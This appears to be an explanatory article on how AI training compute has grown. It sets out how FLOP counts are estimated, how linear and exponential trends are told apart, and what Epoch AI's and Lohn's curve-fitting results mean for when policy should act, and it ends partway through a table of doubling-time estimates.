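# Telling exponential from linear growth in AI compute, and what it means for when policy should act

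## Training compute and the shapes its growth can take

Training an AI model means running an enormous number of arithmetic operations on specialised chips. Researchers count these in FLOP, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication in the number format that computers use for fractions. A model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps databases on AI development, estimated that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Its estimate for Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, is about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 25 times as much.

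Compute is one of three technical inputs to AI, along with data and algorithms. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that compute is the easiest of the three for governments to regulate. Chips are physical objects, and a handful of companies control the key steps in making them. Large clusters draw a lot of power and are hard to hide, and the operations they perform can be counted. Data and algorithms, by contrast, are easy to copy and share.

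Training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026 that defines frontier models as the top five by compute. Laws on AI take years to write and enforce, so a legislature that wants its rules to fit the models that exist when they take effect needs a forecast. That forecast depends on whether compute rises by the same amount each year, whether it multiplies by the same factor each year, or whether its growth has already begun to slow.

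### Four quantities that share one name

Growth figures for "AI compute" often seem to contradict each other when they measure different things.

The fivefold figure is about single training runs. *AI and Compute*, OpenAI's 2018 analysis, used compute per run rather than the capacity of the biggest data centre because OpenAI expected compute per run to track the power of the best models most closely. This measure leaves out everything else a developer does with its chips. Companies run many experiments before the final run, and Epoch AI found that final runs made up less than half of spending on research and development compute at all three companies it compared: OpenAI and the Chinese firms MiniMax and Z.ai.

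Chip sales are a flow, an amount per quarter. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database expresses them in H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of Nvidia's H100, the most common AI chip of 2023 and 2024. One of Google's TPUv7 chips counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents. Chip companies do not consistently publish unit sales, so Epoch AI estimates them. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) describes splitting the revenue that Nvidia and AMD report among chip models, then dividing by an estimated average price. Most of the resulting 90% intervals span a factor of about two. Epoch AI finds that sales in H100-equivalents have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023.

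Installed chips are a stock, equal to all past sales minus the chips that have failed or been retired. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. That total counts chips that were delivered and ready to install, including some still waiting for a data centre.

Stock and flow can grow at different rates in the same year. Epoch AI estimates that the global stock tripled in 2025, while newly installed compute was 2.7 times that of 2024. If the stock was 100 units at the end of 2024, then 2025 added 200 units and 2024 added about 74 (200 divided by 2.7), which leaves 26 from all earlier years. By the end of 2025, about nine tenths of the world's AI computing power was therefore less than two years old (ignoring retirements). If sales grew by a constant factor each year, the stock would eventually grow by that factor too.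 When sales growth slows, as it has since 2023, the stock keeps growing faster than sales for a while.

Total computing capacity is easily confused with sales of new capacity. On an earlier page, Epoch AI states that total available capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, but the regression behind that figure uses quarterly sales. Epoch AI has also measured the total directly, though only for Nvidia's chips and over a longer period. Their combined computing power has grown about 2.3-fold a year since 2019.

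Finally, a trained model uses compute every time someone asks it a question, as Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* points out. This is called inference, and OpenAI wrote in 2018 that it already accounted for most neural-network compute. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) found that demand for tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write, was apparently growing much faster than the capacity to serve them. That capacity does not simply follow the number of chips. A November 2026 item in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts growth in capacity for agentic inference (running models that carry out tasks over many steps) at 4.6-fold in a year in which computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

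Chip sales are a fairly weak guide to the next big training run, because the buyer may spread the chips over many sites or use them to serve customers. Data on the largest single site are a better guide. Epoch AI finds that the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is slower than the growth of training runs but faster than the recent growth of sales. From here on, "compute" on its own means training compute.

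### Estimating the compute of a training run

Developers often leave the FLOP count out of their papers, so outsiders have to reconstruct it. OpenAI's 2018 analysis set out two ways to do this, and Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, credit it with introducing them. AlexNet, the image-recognition network whose 2012 success helped start the current era of AI, is the worked example for both.

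One way is to count operations. Processing a single image took AlexNet about 0.75 billion multiply-and-add steps. Each step is two operations, which gives a factor of 2. Training also requires a backward pass, in which the computer works out how to adjust the network after each example. That pass costs about twice as much as the forward one, so the whole cycle brings a factor of 3. The training set held 1.2 million images and the network went through it 90 times:

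1.2 million × 90 × 0.75 billion × 2 × 3 ≈ 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

OpenAI states the result as 0.0054 petaflop/s-days. A petaflop/s-day is the number of operations a machine completes in a day at 10¹⁵ operations per second, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. It is an amount of work, like a kilowatt-hour. "FLOPS" usually means operations per second, which is a speed, though many writers, including OpenAI, also use it for amounts. The factors as printed multiply to 4.86 × 10¹⁷, or 0.0056 petaflop/s-days, so OpenAI presumably rounded one of them, but the difference is too small to matter here.

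The other way needs no knowledge of the network at all, only of the hardware: number of chips × peak speed × training time × utilisation. Utilisation is the share of its theoretical peak that a chip achieves in practice. OpenAI assumed 33% for graphics chips (GPUs), based on its own experience, unless it knew better. The AlexNet paper reports five to six days of training on two GTX 580 cards, each with a peak of 1.58 × 10¹² operations per second:

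2 × 1.58 × 10¹² per second × 5.5 days × 0.33 ≈ 5.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, or 0.0058 petaflop/s-days

The two answers differ by about 7%. OpenAI gives both calculations for four other systems, and the widest gap is for Neural Architecture Search, at 22 petaflop/s-days by counting and 31 by chip time. This agreement is reassuring, but both calculations are only possible for systems whose papers give plenty of detail. For Google's translation system, OpenAI had to guess. The production version had used 100 to 1,000 times as much data as a research version but had passed over it once instead of ten times, which implies 10 to 100 times the compute. OpenAI therefore multiplied the research version's hardware time by about 32, the geometric mean of 10 and 100.

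OpenAI claims its estimates are accurate to within a factor of 2 to 3 overall, but only to within a factor of ten for systems from before 2012. When compute grows fivefold a year, a factor of 2 equals about five months of growth and a factor of 3 about eight. Errors of that size hardly matter over a decade in which compute rises several million-fold, but over a single year they are nearly as large as the growth itself.

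Under the hardware formula, developers can increase training compute by using more chips, running them for longer or buying faster ones. Epoch AI attributes the rise in training compute to all three.

### Five shapes of growth

C(t) is training compute t years after some starting date, and C₀ is its value at the start. Charts of compute use either an ordinary vertical axis, where evenly spaced marks rise by a fixed amount (10, 20, 30), or a logarithmic one, where they rise by a fixed factor (10, 100, 1,000).

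Linear growth adds the same amount a in every year:

C(t) = C₀ + a × t

Linear growth is a straight line on an ordinary axis. On a logarithmic axis, it is a curve that climbs steeply at first and then flattens, because each constant addition is a smaller share of the total. The best-known linear trend in the field is in test results, not compute. The top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

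Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor g in every year:

C(t) = C₀ × g^t

Exponential growth plotted on an ordinary axis is a curve that stays near the bottom and then rises steeply, while on a logarithmic axis it is a straight line. If compute multiplies by g each year, the slope of that line is log₁₀ g, the number of orders of magnitude gained per year. Fivefold annual growth has a slope of about 0.7.

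A kinked exponential has one factor, g₁, before a break date T and another, g₂, after it:

C(t) = C₀ × g₁^t up to T, and C₀ × g₁^T × g₂^(t − T) from then on

When exponential growth changes rate, a logarithmic plot shows two straight segments that meet at an angle. On an ordinary axis the kink is usually invisible because the early values are too small to see. In Sevilla and colleagues' data on 121 systems, compute doubled about every 21 months from 1952 to 2010, and then about every 6 months once deep learning (the training of large neural networks) took off. In its 2024 study of training compute, Epoch AI also tried a discontinuous variant, in which compute jumps at the break date and its growth rate changes.

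Logistic growth has a ceiling, K:

C(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r × (t − m)))

In this formula, r is the initial growth rate, equal to the natural logarithm of the initial yearly factor, and m is the date at which compute reaches half of K. The curve is S-shaped on an ordinary axis, while on a logarithmic axis it starts as a straight line and gradually flattens to horizontal. Well before m, the formula is almost exactly an exponential. At m, compute is half of what that exponential would give, a difference no larger than the error OpenAI allows for a single estimate. Epoch AI's comparison of curves did not include a logistic curve.

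With hyperbolic growth the rate itself keeps rising, and the curve reaches infinity at a finite date D:

C(t) = A / (D − t)^k

A and k are positive constants that set the scale and the steepness. On an ordinary axis, the curve looks much like an exponential, but it becomes vertical as it approaches D. On a logarithmic axis, it bends upwards, whereas an exponential is straight. With k = 1, compute doubles each time the remaining time halves, so starting eight years before D, the next three doublings take four years, two years and one year. The stock of chips is finite, so the formula must fail at some point before D. It can still describe a period of accelerating growth, and Epoch AI included it among its candidate curves for that purpose.

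### From yearly factor to doubling time

Some sources state exponential growth as a yearly factor, others as a doubling time. Converting is simple. If compute multiplies by g in 12 months, it multiplies by g^(d/12) in d months. Setting this equal to 2 and solving for d gives

doubling time in months = 12 × ln 2 / ln g

where ln is the natural logarithm. In the other direction, g = 2^(12/d). Applied to the rates that come up most often:

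| Yearly factor | Doubling time | Orders of magnitude per year | Growth over three years | Where the rate comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5x | 9 months | 0.40 | 16x | Computing power of chips sold per quarter, since 2024 |
| 3.3x | 7 months | 0.52 | 36x | The same, since 2022 |
| 5x | 5.2 months | 0.70 | 125x | Training compute of frontier language models, since 2020 |
| 11.5x | 3.4 months | 1.06 | about 1,500x | Training compute in OpenAI's 2018 analysis |

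Doubling times can make large differences in growth look small. Starting from the same level, compute that doubles every 3.4 months will be twelve times as large after three years as compute that doubles every 5.2 months. Rounding can also hide differences. OpenAI's text gives the growth rate as "roughly a factor of 10 each year", which corresponds to a doubling time of 3.6 months, while the 3.4 months in its later addendum corresponds to 11.5-fold annual growth.

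The first two rows of the table also measure different things from the last two, so chip sales doubling every nine months and the compute used in training runs doubling every five months can both be correct.

### Why the shape matters when rules take years

Suppose training compute was 100 units last year and is 500 today. These two observations fit linear growth of 400 units a year and exponential growth of fivefold a year equally well. If a government decides to act now and its rule takes effect in three years, linear growth will have brought compute to 1,700 units by then, a little over three times today's level. Exponential growth will have brought it to 62,500, which is 125 times today's level. Rules written around today's models, with some margin, could still work if growth is linear. If it is exponential, a legal threshold set at today's largest training run would stop distinguishing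 frontier models from others long before the rule took effect.

An exponential forecast can be too high or too low if growth takes another shape. If annual growth drops from fivefold to 2.5-fold on the day of the decision (a kinked exponential), compute reaches about 7,800 units after three years, and a rule designed for 62,500 overshoots by a factor of eight. Near the ceiling of a logistic curve, model size changes very little during a delay. Under hyperbolic growth, the exponential forecast is too low because each doubling takes less time than the one before, so a government that plans around the last doubling time will have less time than it expects.

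In 2018, OpenAI used its own chart to argue for early action. It acknowledged that past trends cannot show how long growth will last, but held that even a reasonable chance of rapid gains made it critical to start work on safety and misuse immediately. This argument needs only a decent probability that exponential growth will continue, a much weaker requirement than knowing the shape of the curve. But it does not settle which rules to write, which depends a good deal on that shape.

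Exponential growth also makes the evidence lawmakers rely on go out of date quickly. If the compute used in the largest training runs grows fivefold each year, an inquiry that spends two years studying the largest model will publish its report when the largest model uses 25 times as much compute.

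## How to tell linear from exponential growth

A straight line and an exponential curve fit any two observations equally well. With a third, forecasters can start to tell them apart. They can compare the differences between successive values with the ratios, look for a straight line on a logarithmic axis, predict a value they left out of the fit, or score rival curves with formal statistics. Comparing ratios takes a minute with a calculator. Formal scoring needs data on dozens of AI models, but it can also detect a change in the exponential growth rate that forecasters would miss in a quick look at the numbers.

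### Differences and ratios

The simplest test is to subtract each value from the next, then divide each value by the one before, and see which set of results stays constant. One table in *Identifying Functions*, a school exercise from Illustrative Mathematics, lists the values 6, 9, 12 and 15. Every difference is 3, so the growth is linear. Another lists 7, 14, 28 and 56, where every ratio is 2, so the growth is exponential.

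The values in a third table, 6, 9, 14 and 21, come from the quadratic formula x² + 5, so their growth is neither linear nor exponential. Yet the ratios between successive values are 1.50, 1.56 and 1.50. Anyone who measured these values with an error of a few per cent would call the ratios constant and the growth exponential. With the next two values, 30 and 41, the ratios fall to 1.43 and 1.37. A steady ratio over three or four observations is therefore weak evidence that it will stay steady.

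AI models do not come out at equal intervals, so the test needs a small adjustment. For two models released t years apart, with training compute C₁ and C₂:

yearly gain = (C₂ − C₁) / t

yearly factor = (C₂ / C₁)^(1/t)

For example, Epoch AI estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-3, from late May 2020, took 3 × 10²³ FLOP. It estimates 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4, from March 2023, and 4.6 × 10²⁶ for Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025.

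| Interval | Length | Yearly gain | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 to GPT-4 | 2.79 years | 7.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 4.5x |
| GPT-4 to Grok-3 | 1.93 years | 2.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 5.1x |

The amount added per year was 32 times as large in the second interval, while the yearly growth factor rose by only about an eighth. Exponential growth therefore fits far better than linear growth.

### Why forecasters work with logarithms

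A logarithmic chart applies the ratio test visually, because exponential growth appears on it as a straight line. The base-10 logarithms of the three estimates are 23.5, 25.3 and 26.7, and the line through them climbs by 0.65 orders of magnitude a year and then by 0.70, which looks nearly straight. In *Frontier training compute*, Poleg plots the largest estimate to date on a logarithmic chart for every month from 2010 to August 2026 and concludes that compute is still growing exponentially rather than linearly. That conclusion is broadly right, but a chart of records is a poor way to spot a slowdown. A record can never fall, so the line stays flat until the next one is set, and at first a real slowdown looks the same as the ordinary wait between records.

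A better reason to use logarithms than the look of the chart is that errors in compute estimates are proportional. Researchers estimate training compute by multiplying several factors, whether they work from the hardware or count operations. For language models, Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which explains how the organisation fills gaps in its database, gives the count as 6 × parameters × training examples × passes through the data (parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model). An error in any one factor changes the estimate by the same proportion, however large the model. For example, large training runs typically reach 30% to 50% hardware utilisation. Assuming 30% when the true figure is 50% makes the estimate 40% too low, for AlexNet as much as for Grok-3.

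In FLOP, though, the two errors are nothing alike. Forty per cent of AlexNet's compute is about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, and 40% of Grok-3's is about 2 × 10²⁶. The usual way to fit a curve is least squares, which means choosing the curve with the smallest sum of squared gaps between itself and the data. On raw FLOP counts, the squared gap for one recent model would swamp those of all the earlier ones, and the fit would depend almost entirely on the last year or two. Taking logarithms solves this, because the logarithm of a product is a sum:

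log C = log(chips) + log(time) + log(peak speed) + log(utilisation)

Errors of the same proportion now have the same size everywhere on the chart, and every model counts equally.

Epoch AI aims for 90% confidence that the true value is within a factor of 3 (half an order of magnitude) of a compute estimate it labels "confident", a factor of 10 (one order) for "likely", and a factor of 31 (one and a half orders) for "speculative". It uses "speculative" when researchers know neither the hardware nor the training time and have to work from credible ranges, as with GPT-4.

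### Predicting a point left out of the fit

A curve that passes close to the data it was fitted to has not proved much, since a flexible enough curve can pass through anything. It is a harder test to hide one observation, fit the curve to the rest and then check the prediction. With GPT-3 and GPT-4 as the known points and Grok-3 as the hidden one, the two forecasts for February 2025 are:

linear: 2 × 10²⁵ + 1.93 × 7.1 × 10²⁴ ≈ 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP

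exponential: 2 × 10²⁵ × 4.5^1.93 ≈ 3.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP

The estimate for Grok-3 is 4.6 × 10²⁶, so the exponential forecast is about 20% too low and the linear forecast is too low by a factor of nearly 14.

This result depends heavily on the middle point, GPT-4. If GPT-4 took 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, three times the estimate and well within the range that the "speculative" label allows, the linear forecast for Grok-3 rises to 1.0 × 10²⁶, too low by a factor of 4.5. The exponential forecast rises to 2.3 × 10²⁷, too high by a factor of 5, so the linear forecast would be slightly closer. If GPT-4 took a third of the estimate, both forecasts fall far short of Grok-3, which would suggest that the growth rate itself was rising.

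The choice of points matters as much as their accuracy. GPT-4.5 came out in the same month as Grok-3 and would be a natural third point after GPT-3 and GPT-4. In a 2025 list, Epoch AI estimated its training compute at 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and marked the estimate as low-precision. That is nearly twice the linear forecast and about a sixth of the exponential one, so these three points fit linear growth better. Grok-3 is the better choice for studying the largest training runs, since it has the highest estimate on that list, but an analyst has to choose that rule before seeing the results. Even five points from a single product line are too few. For OpenAI's flagship GPT models alone, Epoch AI found growth of 10.9x a year, with a 90% interval from 4 to 63, and set the figure aside as too noisy.

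More history makes the test much stronger. AlexNet took about 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2012. A straight line from AlexNet through GPT-3 predicts 4 × 10²³ FLOP for March 2023, and GPT-4 used about 50 times that. An exponential through the same two points predicts 4 × 10²⁵, which is within a factor of 2. This time, the exponential still fits better if the GPT-4 estimate is off by a factor of 3 in either direction, because an error of that size is small compared with the more than 600,000-fold rise in compute between AlexNet and GPT-3. With only one year of history, in which compute rises fivefold, the linear forecast for the next year is 1.8 times today's level and the exponential forecast is 5 times. Those forecasts differ by less than a factor of 3, so an error in one estimate could hide the difference.

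Three hand-picked points can show that a straight line is badly wrong when compute has grown by several orders of magnitude between them. They cannot establish that growth is exactly exponential or what the rate is, let alone whether the rate changed along the way.

### Three formal tools

Forecasters fit several curves to all the models in a sample and compare the results. A curve with more adjustable parameters always fits at least as well as a simpler curve that is a special case of it. For example, a kinked exponential becomes a simple exponential when its growth rate is the same on both sides of the break. A fair comparison therefore has to account for the extra parameters.

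The Bayesian Information Criterion, or BIC, does it with an explicit penalty:

BIC = k × ln n − 2 × ln L

Here k is the number of adjustable parameters, n is the number of models in the sample, and L is the likelihood, a measure of how probable the observed data are under the best-fitting version of the curve. A lower BIC is better. Each extra parameter adds ln n to the BIC, which is 5.8 for a sample of 333 models, so it is worth including only if it improves the fit by at least that much. If two curves seemed equally plausible beforehand, a difference of d in BIC corresponds to odds of roughly e^(d/2) to 1. A difference of 2 means odds of less than 3 to 1, and a difference of 10 means about 150 to 1.

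Cross-validation repeats the held-out test on different parts of the sample. In the 10-fold version, the analyst splits the sample into ten groups, fits the curve to nine, predicts the tenth, and repeats until every group has been predicted once. The score is the average squared error of the predictions. No explicit penalty for complexity is needed, because a curve that fits noise in the data will predict new points badly. Epoch AI has used a version that leaves out one model or model family at a time to check a different method, which infers a model's training compute from its test scores. It left out models whose compute it already knew and predicted their compute from the rest. The method gave 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-V2, against a true 1.0 × 10²⁴, and 2.6 × 10²⁵ for the largest Llama 3 model, against 3.8 × 10²⁵. On average, it was off by a factor of 2.2.

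When forecasters cross-validate a trend over time, most of the AI models they hold out were released between models used to fit the curve. A good score therefore means the curve fills gaps well, which is easier than forecasting.

The bootstrap measures how much a result depends on which models are in the sample. The analyst randomly draws a new sample of the same size from the old one, with repeats allowed, so some models appear more than once and others not at all. Refitting the curve to a thousand such samples gives a thousand growth rates, and the range containing the middle 90% of them is a 90% interval. Sevilla and colleagues also multiplied every compute estimate in each round by a random number between ½ and 2, because two methods of estimating the same model's compute had differed by about that much. For the 13 game-playing systems in their data, the 95% interval for the growth rate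 ran from 0.0 to 1.1 orders of magnitude a year, or from no growth to more than twelvefold growth. For the 36 language systems, it ran from 0.6 to 1.0.

These tools work on any quantity measured over time, and forecasters use them on both compute and the length of tasks that AI systems can complete.

### Epoch AI's comparison of four curves

The most thorough published comparison of growth curves for training compute is Epoch AI's from 2024, which uses data up to May of that year. Epoch AI fitted a simple exponential, a kinked exponential, a discontinuous exponential and a hyperbolic curve. One sample held 333 "notable" models, which qualify through citations, record results, wide use or historical importance. Another held only frontier models, those in the top 10 by compute at their release. Epoch AI reports the frontier results with and without AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two Go-playing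 systems from the Google subsidiary DeepMind that used far more compute than any other system of their time.

| Sample | Curve | BIC relative to simple exponential | Bootstrap samples in which it beats the simple exponential | Cross-validation error | Growth per year (after the break, if any) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 333 notable models | Simple | 0 | | 3.27 | 4.1x |
| | Kinked | +6.2 | 42% | 3.27 | 5.6x |
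| | Discontinuous | +9.5 | 46% | 3.28 | 4.6x |
| | Hyperbolic | +2.7 | 24% | 3.24 | rising |
| Top 10, without the AlphaGo systems | Simple | 0 | | 0.53 | 5.3x |
| | Kinked | −20.9 | 100% | 0.51 | 4.2x |
| | Discontinuous | −19.2 | 100% | 0.54 | 4.8x |
| | Hyperbolic | +39.1 | 0% | 0.76 | rising |
| Top 10, with the AlphaGo systems | Simple | 0 | | 0.74 | 5.3x |
| | Kinked | −37.9 | 100% | 0.63 | 3.3x |
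| | Discontinuous | −44.2 | 100% | 0.60 | 4.4x |
| | Hyperbolic | +36.7 | 0% | 1.02 | rising |

For the notable models, no curve reliably beat the simple exponential, which gives growth of 4.1x a year with a 90% interval of 3.7 to 4.6. The other three curves have worse BIC scores, and the cross-validation errors are practically identical. The simple exponential's advantage is weak, though, since both curves with a break came out ahead in more than 40% of the bootstrap samples. The published test results also imply that Epoch AI counted three extra parameters for the kinked curve, although it adds only a second growth rate and a break date. A stricter count is defensible, because searching for the best break date adds more flexibility than one ordinary parameter. But with two extra parameters, the kinked curve's BIC deficit would shrink from 6.2 to about 0.4, effectively a tie. Epoch AI concluded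 that it could not rule out an acceleration.

The bootstrap also shows how a flexible curve can produce unreliable estimates. For the kinked curve on notable models, the interval for the recent growth rate runs from 3.9x to an implausible 100,000x or more a year. The interval for the break date extends to October 2023, and the analysis required only ten models on each side of a break. In some samples, the second rate is therefore presumably estimated from a handful of models released within a few months of one another.

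The result is much clearer at the frontier. A kinked curve, with growth slowing around 2018, beat the simple exponential in all 1,000 bootstrap samples. Its BIC is lower by 21 without the AlphaGo systems, which by the rule above means odds of about 35,000 to 1 in its favor, and lower by 38 with them. After the break, compute grew 4.2x a year (90% interval 3.6 to 4.9) without the AlphaGo systems and 3.3x with them. Epoch AI prefers the version without them because most of their compute went on simulating games to produce training data.

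Changing the definition of the frontier makes little difference. For every cut-off from the top 5 to the top 20, the average growth rate since 2010 stays between 5.1x and 5.5x, and a curve with a break has a BIC at least 37 points better than the simple exponential.

The date of the slowdown is less certain than its existence. The estimated range is October 2016 to August 2019, labeled an 80% interval in the article's main text and a 90% interval in its appendix. Allowing the slope to change also improves prediction very little. Without the AlphaGo systems, it reduces the cross-validation error only from 0.53 to 0.51, and the discontinuous curve does slightly worse than the simple one. The change of slope is probably real, but it is small compared with the scatter of individual models around the line.

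Epoch AI guesses that growth slowed after about 2018 because developers could no longer scale up quickly just by using more of the existing hardware. Earlier experiments had been small compared with what was available, but those beyond roughly 10²² FLOP needed large dedicated clusters and better chips, which take longer to arrange.

Hyperbolic growth fits frontier models much worse than simple exponential growth does. Its BIC is worse by 37 to 39, and it was not the best fit in any bootstrap sample. This is expected, because a hyperbolic curve's growth rate must rise, and the growth of compute in these models slowed. Among notable models, its BIC is only 2.7 worse and its cross-validation error is the lowest by a small margin, so the evidence there is close to neutral.

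Compute growth also slowed for language models. The compute used by the ten largest at any time grew about tenfold a year on average from June 2017, when Google researchers introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. A kinked curve fit better than a simple exponential in 98% of bootstrap samples, with the break in mid-2020 and growth of 5.0x a year afterwards (interval 3.1 to 7.3). Epoch AI's interpretation is that language models started well below the largest systems of other kinds, caught up around the time of GPT-3 and then grew at the same pace. Extrapolating a single exponential fitted to the whole period would have given a yearly growth factor roughly twice the correct one.

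BIC and cross-validation do not always favour the same curve. For Google DeepMind's own largest models, curves with a break score 26 to 34 points better on BIC than the simple exponential, but all of them predict held-out models worse. Epoch AI chose the simple exponential, which seems right, because a break that only BIC supports may reflect a few unusual releases rather than a trend that will continue.

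### Lohn's kinked fit

Half a year earlier, *Scaling AI* (Lohn, 2023) had reached a similar result by a different method. Andrew Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, used an earlier version of the same database and kept only models with at least 10% of the previous record holder's compute. On a logarithmic chart, a kinked line fit the data better than a straight one by 32 points of BIC, and the scale he cites counts a difference of 5 to 10 as strong evidence. Using the Akaike Information Criterion, which penalizes extra parameters differently, he puts the chance that the straight line is the better model at one in fifty million.

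Odds like these warrant some caution because they compare only two particular curves, assume that each model's error is independent of the others, and treat the choice of sample as given. Epoch AI objects to sampling only record-setting models because this is more sensitive to outliers than a running top 10. One enormous training run raises the record that every later model has to beat to enter the sample. Still, two selection rules lead to the same conclusion, and that agreement matters more than the exact odds from either.

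The two studies differ more in their interpretation of the slowdown. Lohn writes that growth in compute for the largest models "appears to be slowing", probably because of cost and diminishing returns. He also notes that the gaps between successive GPT models grew from about 250 days to 500 and then 1,000. But in a kinked exponential, the growth rate drops once and growth is then exponential at the lower rate, which is no reason to expect a second drop. Longer gaps also don't imply slower growth if the jumps get bigger. GPT-4 used about 67 times as much compute as GPT-3, which works out to growth of 4.5x a year. Grok-3, which came 14 months after Lohn's paper, used far more compute than GPT-4, in line with growth of 4x to 5x a year.

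### Forecasting GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra from GPT-3

All of these fits describe past data. Epoch AI also made a projection that was closer to a real forecast. It started from GPT-3, the largest model at the start of the decade, and projected forward to the release dates of GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, a Google model from December 2023.

| Growth rate | Data behind the rate | Forecast for GPT-4 | Forecast for Gemini Ultra |
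|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2x | Notable models, 2010 to June 2020 | 8 × 10²⁴ | 2 × 10²⁵ |
| 4x | Low end of the recommended range, data to May 2024 | 1 × 10²⁵ | 4 × 10²⁵ |
| 5x | High end of the recommended range, data to May 2024 | 3 × 10²⁵ | 8 × 10²⁵ |
| 6.9x | Top 10 models, 2010 to June 2020 | 7 × 10²⁵ | 3 × 10²⁶ |
| Estimated actual compute | | 2 × 10²⁵ | 5 × 10²⁵ |

Rates of 4x and 5x bracket both models, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because the data behind those rates include GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. A forecaster in June 2020 would have had only the rates of 3.2x and 6.9x. Epoch AI gives these rates but not the forecasts, which follow from multiplication. The forecasts for GPT-4 span a factor of about 9, and those for Gemini Ultra a factor of about 15. The estimates for both models fall within these ranges, so exponential growth passes the test, but the ranges are wide enough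 to make the test easy to pass.

The 6.9x growth rate, which comes from the largest models and so would have seemed the obvious choice for predicting the next one, overestimates GPT-4's compute by a factor of 3 and Gemini Ultra's by a factor of 5. The error grows with time, as we would expect if the growth rate had dropped.

### Is one rate holding or falling?

Strictly linear growth is not a plausible description of training compute. Epoch AI reports that the compute of the five largest language models has risen about 10,000-fold since 2020. If that increase had been linear over six years, compute would have risen roughly 1,700-fold in the first year and only 20% in the last. The record of model releases shows no such pattern, and Epoch AI did not include a linear curve in its comparison.

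AI training compute may still be growing at a constant exponential rate, or that rate may have begun to fall. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4x to 6x, but an average over six years is weak evidence about the most recent one. In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, from July 2025, as the largest known training run. At fivefold growth a year, the record would have risen more than sixfold in those 14 months. Public data cannot show whether growth at the very top has slowed or developers have trained larger models without giving outsiders enough information to estimate their compute.

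A fall in the growth rate takes time to detect, even with good data. If growth dropped from 5x a year to 2.5x, actual compute would be half of the old forecast after one year and a quarter after two. The gap would take 19 months to exceed a factor of 3, the margin Epoch AI allows on its most reliable estimates, and nearly five years to exceed the factor of 31 it allows on its least reliable ones. Pooling many models shortens the wait, but only to a limited extent. When Epoch AI fitted only the notable models released between February 2022 and May 2024, it got 4.4x a year with a 90% interval from 1.5x to 11.8x, which is compatible with a sharp slowdown, a sharp acceleration or no change. A logistic curve far below its ceiling is also almost indistinguishable from an exponential, so a good exponential fit up to today does not rule out a ceiling ahead.

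## Doubling-time estimates and short windows

Since 2018, researchers have published doubling times for training compute ranging from 3.4 to about ten months, and one check found more than two years. They estimated the compute of individual models in much the same way. Their results differ mainly because they fitted trends to different years and models.

### From 3.4 months to 5.2

OpenAI fitted its 2018 trend to 15 systems, from AlexNet in September 2012 to AlphaGo Zero and its successor AlphaZero in late 2017. It picked well-known results that used a lot of compute for their time and came with enough detail to estimate that compute. The fitted line gave a doubling time of 3.4 months. The end points alone give the same figure, since OpenAI put AlphaGo Zero's compute at 300,000 times AlexNet's, which is 18.2 doublings over 61 months.

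OpenAI's account of those years describes a few large steps. Until 2014, most researchers trained on one to eight GPUs. From 2014 to 2016, the largest projects used 10 to 100, and adding more brought diminishing returns. New methods, including very large batches of training examples and automated search for network designs, then raised the limit again. Each step removed an obstacle that developers had to remove only once, so the average pace of past steps is weak evidence for the timing of the next. OpenAI still thought it would be "a mistake to be confident" that the trend would stop in the short term. Others used the figure, including two researchers at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology who projected training costs from it in 2022.

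In 2021, Alex Lyzhov checked the trend against seven newer models and argued that growth had stalled. According to Sevilla and colleagues' summary of his analysis, GPT-3, the largest training run of 2020, used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, which is less than one doubling in 31 months. At OpenAI's rate, compute would have doubled about nine times in that period, growing about 550-fold.

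If compute growth slowed at all, it did not slow for long. Grok-3 used about 1,500 times as much compute as GPT-3, a doubling every 5.4 months between May 2020 and February 2025. Lyzhov's comparison understated growth because it started from AlphaGo Zero, an exceptional system, while OpenAI's overstated growth because its window ended with that system. From AlexNet to Grok-3, the doubling time is 5.0 months.

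A projection of OpenAI's trend from AlphaGo Zero would have been too high for Grok-3 by a factor of about 19,000. Compute would have doubled almost 26 times in the 88 months to Grok-3's release, reaching about 9 × 10³⁰ FLOP, while Grok-3's estimated compute is 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Most of the error comes from the assumed growth rate, but some comes from the starting point. Even at today's 5.2-month doubling time, a projection from AlphaGo Zero is too high by a factor of 38, while one from AlexNet is too low by a factor of 2.3.

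Sevilla and colleagues had more data than OpenAI or Lyzhov. They estimated a doubling time of 5.7 months from 93 systems dating from September 2012 to February 2022. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated a doubling time of 5.2 months for the five largest language models at any given time since 2020.

| Analysis | Window | Models | Doubling time in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2012 to 2018 | 15 prominent systems | 3.4 |
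| Lyzhov | 2018 to 2020 | Largest training runs | Over 24 |
| Sevilla and colleagues | September 2012 to February 2022 | 93 milestone systems | 5.7 (4.9 to 6.8) |
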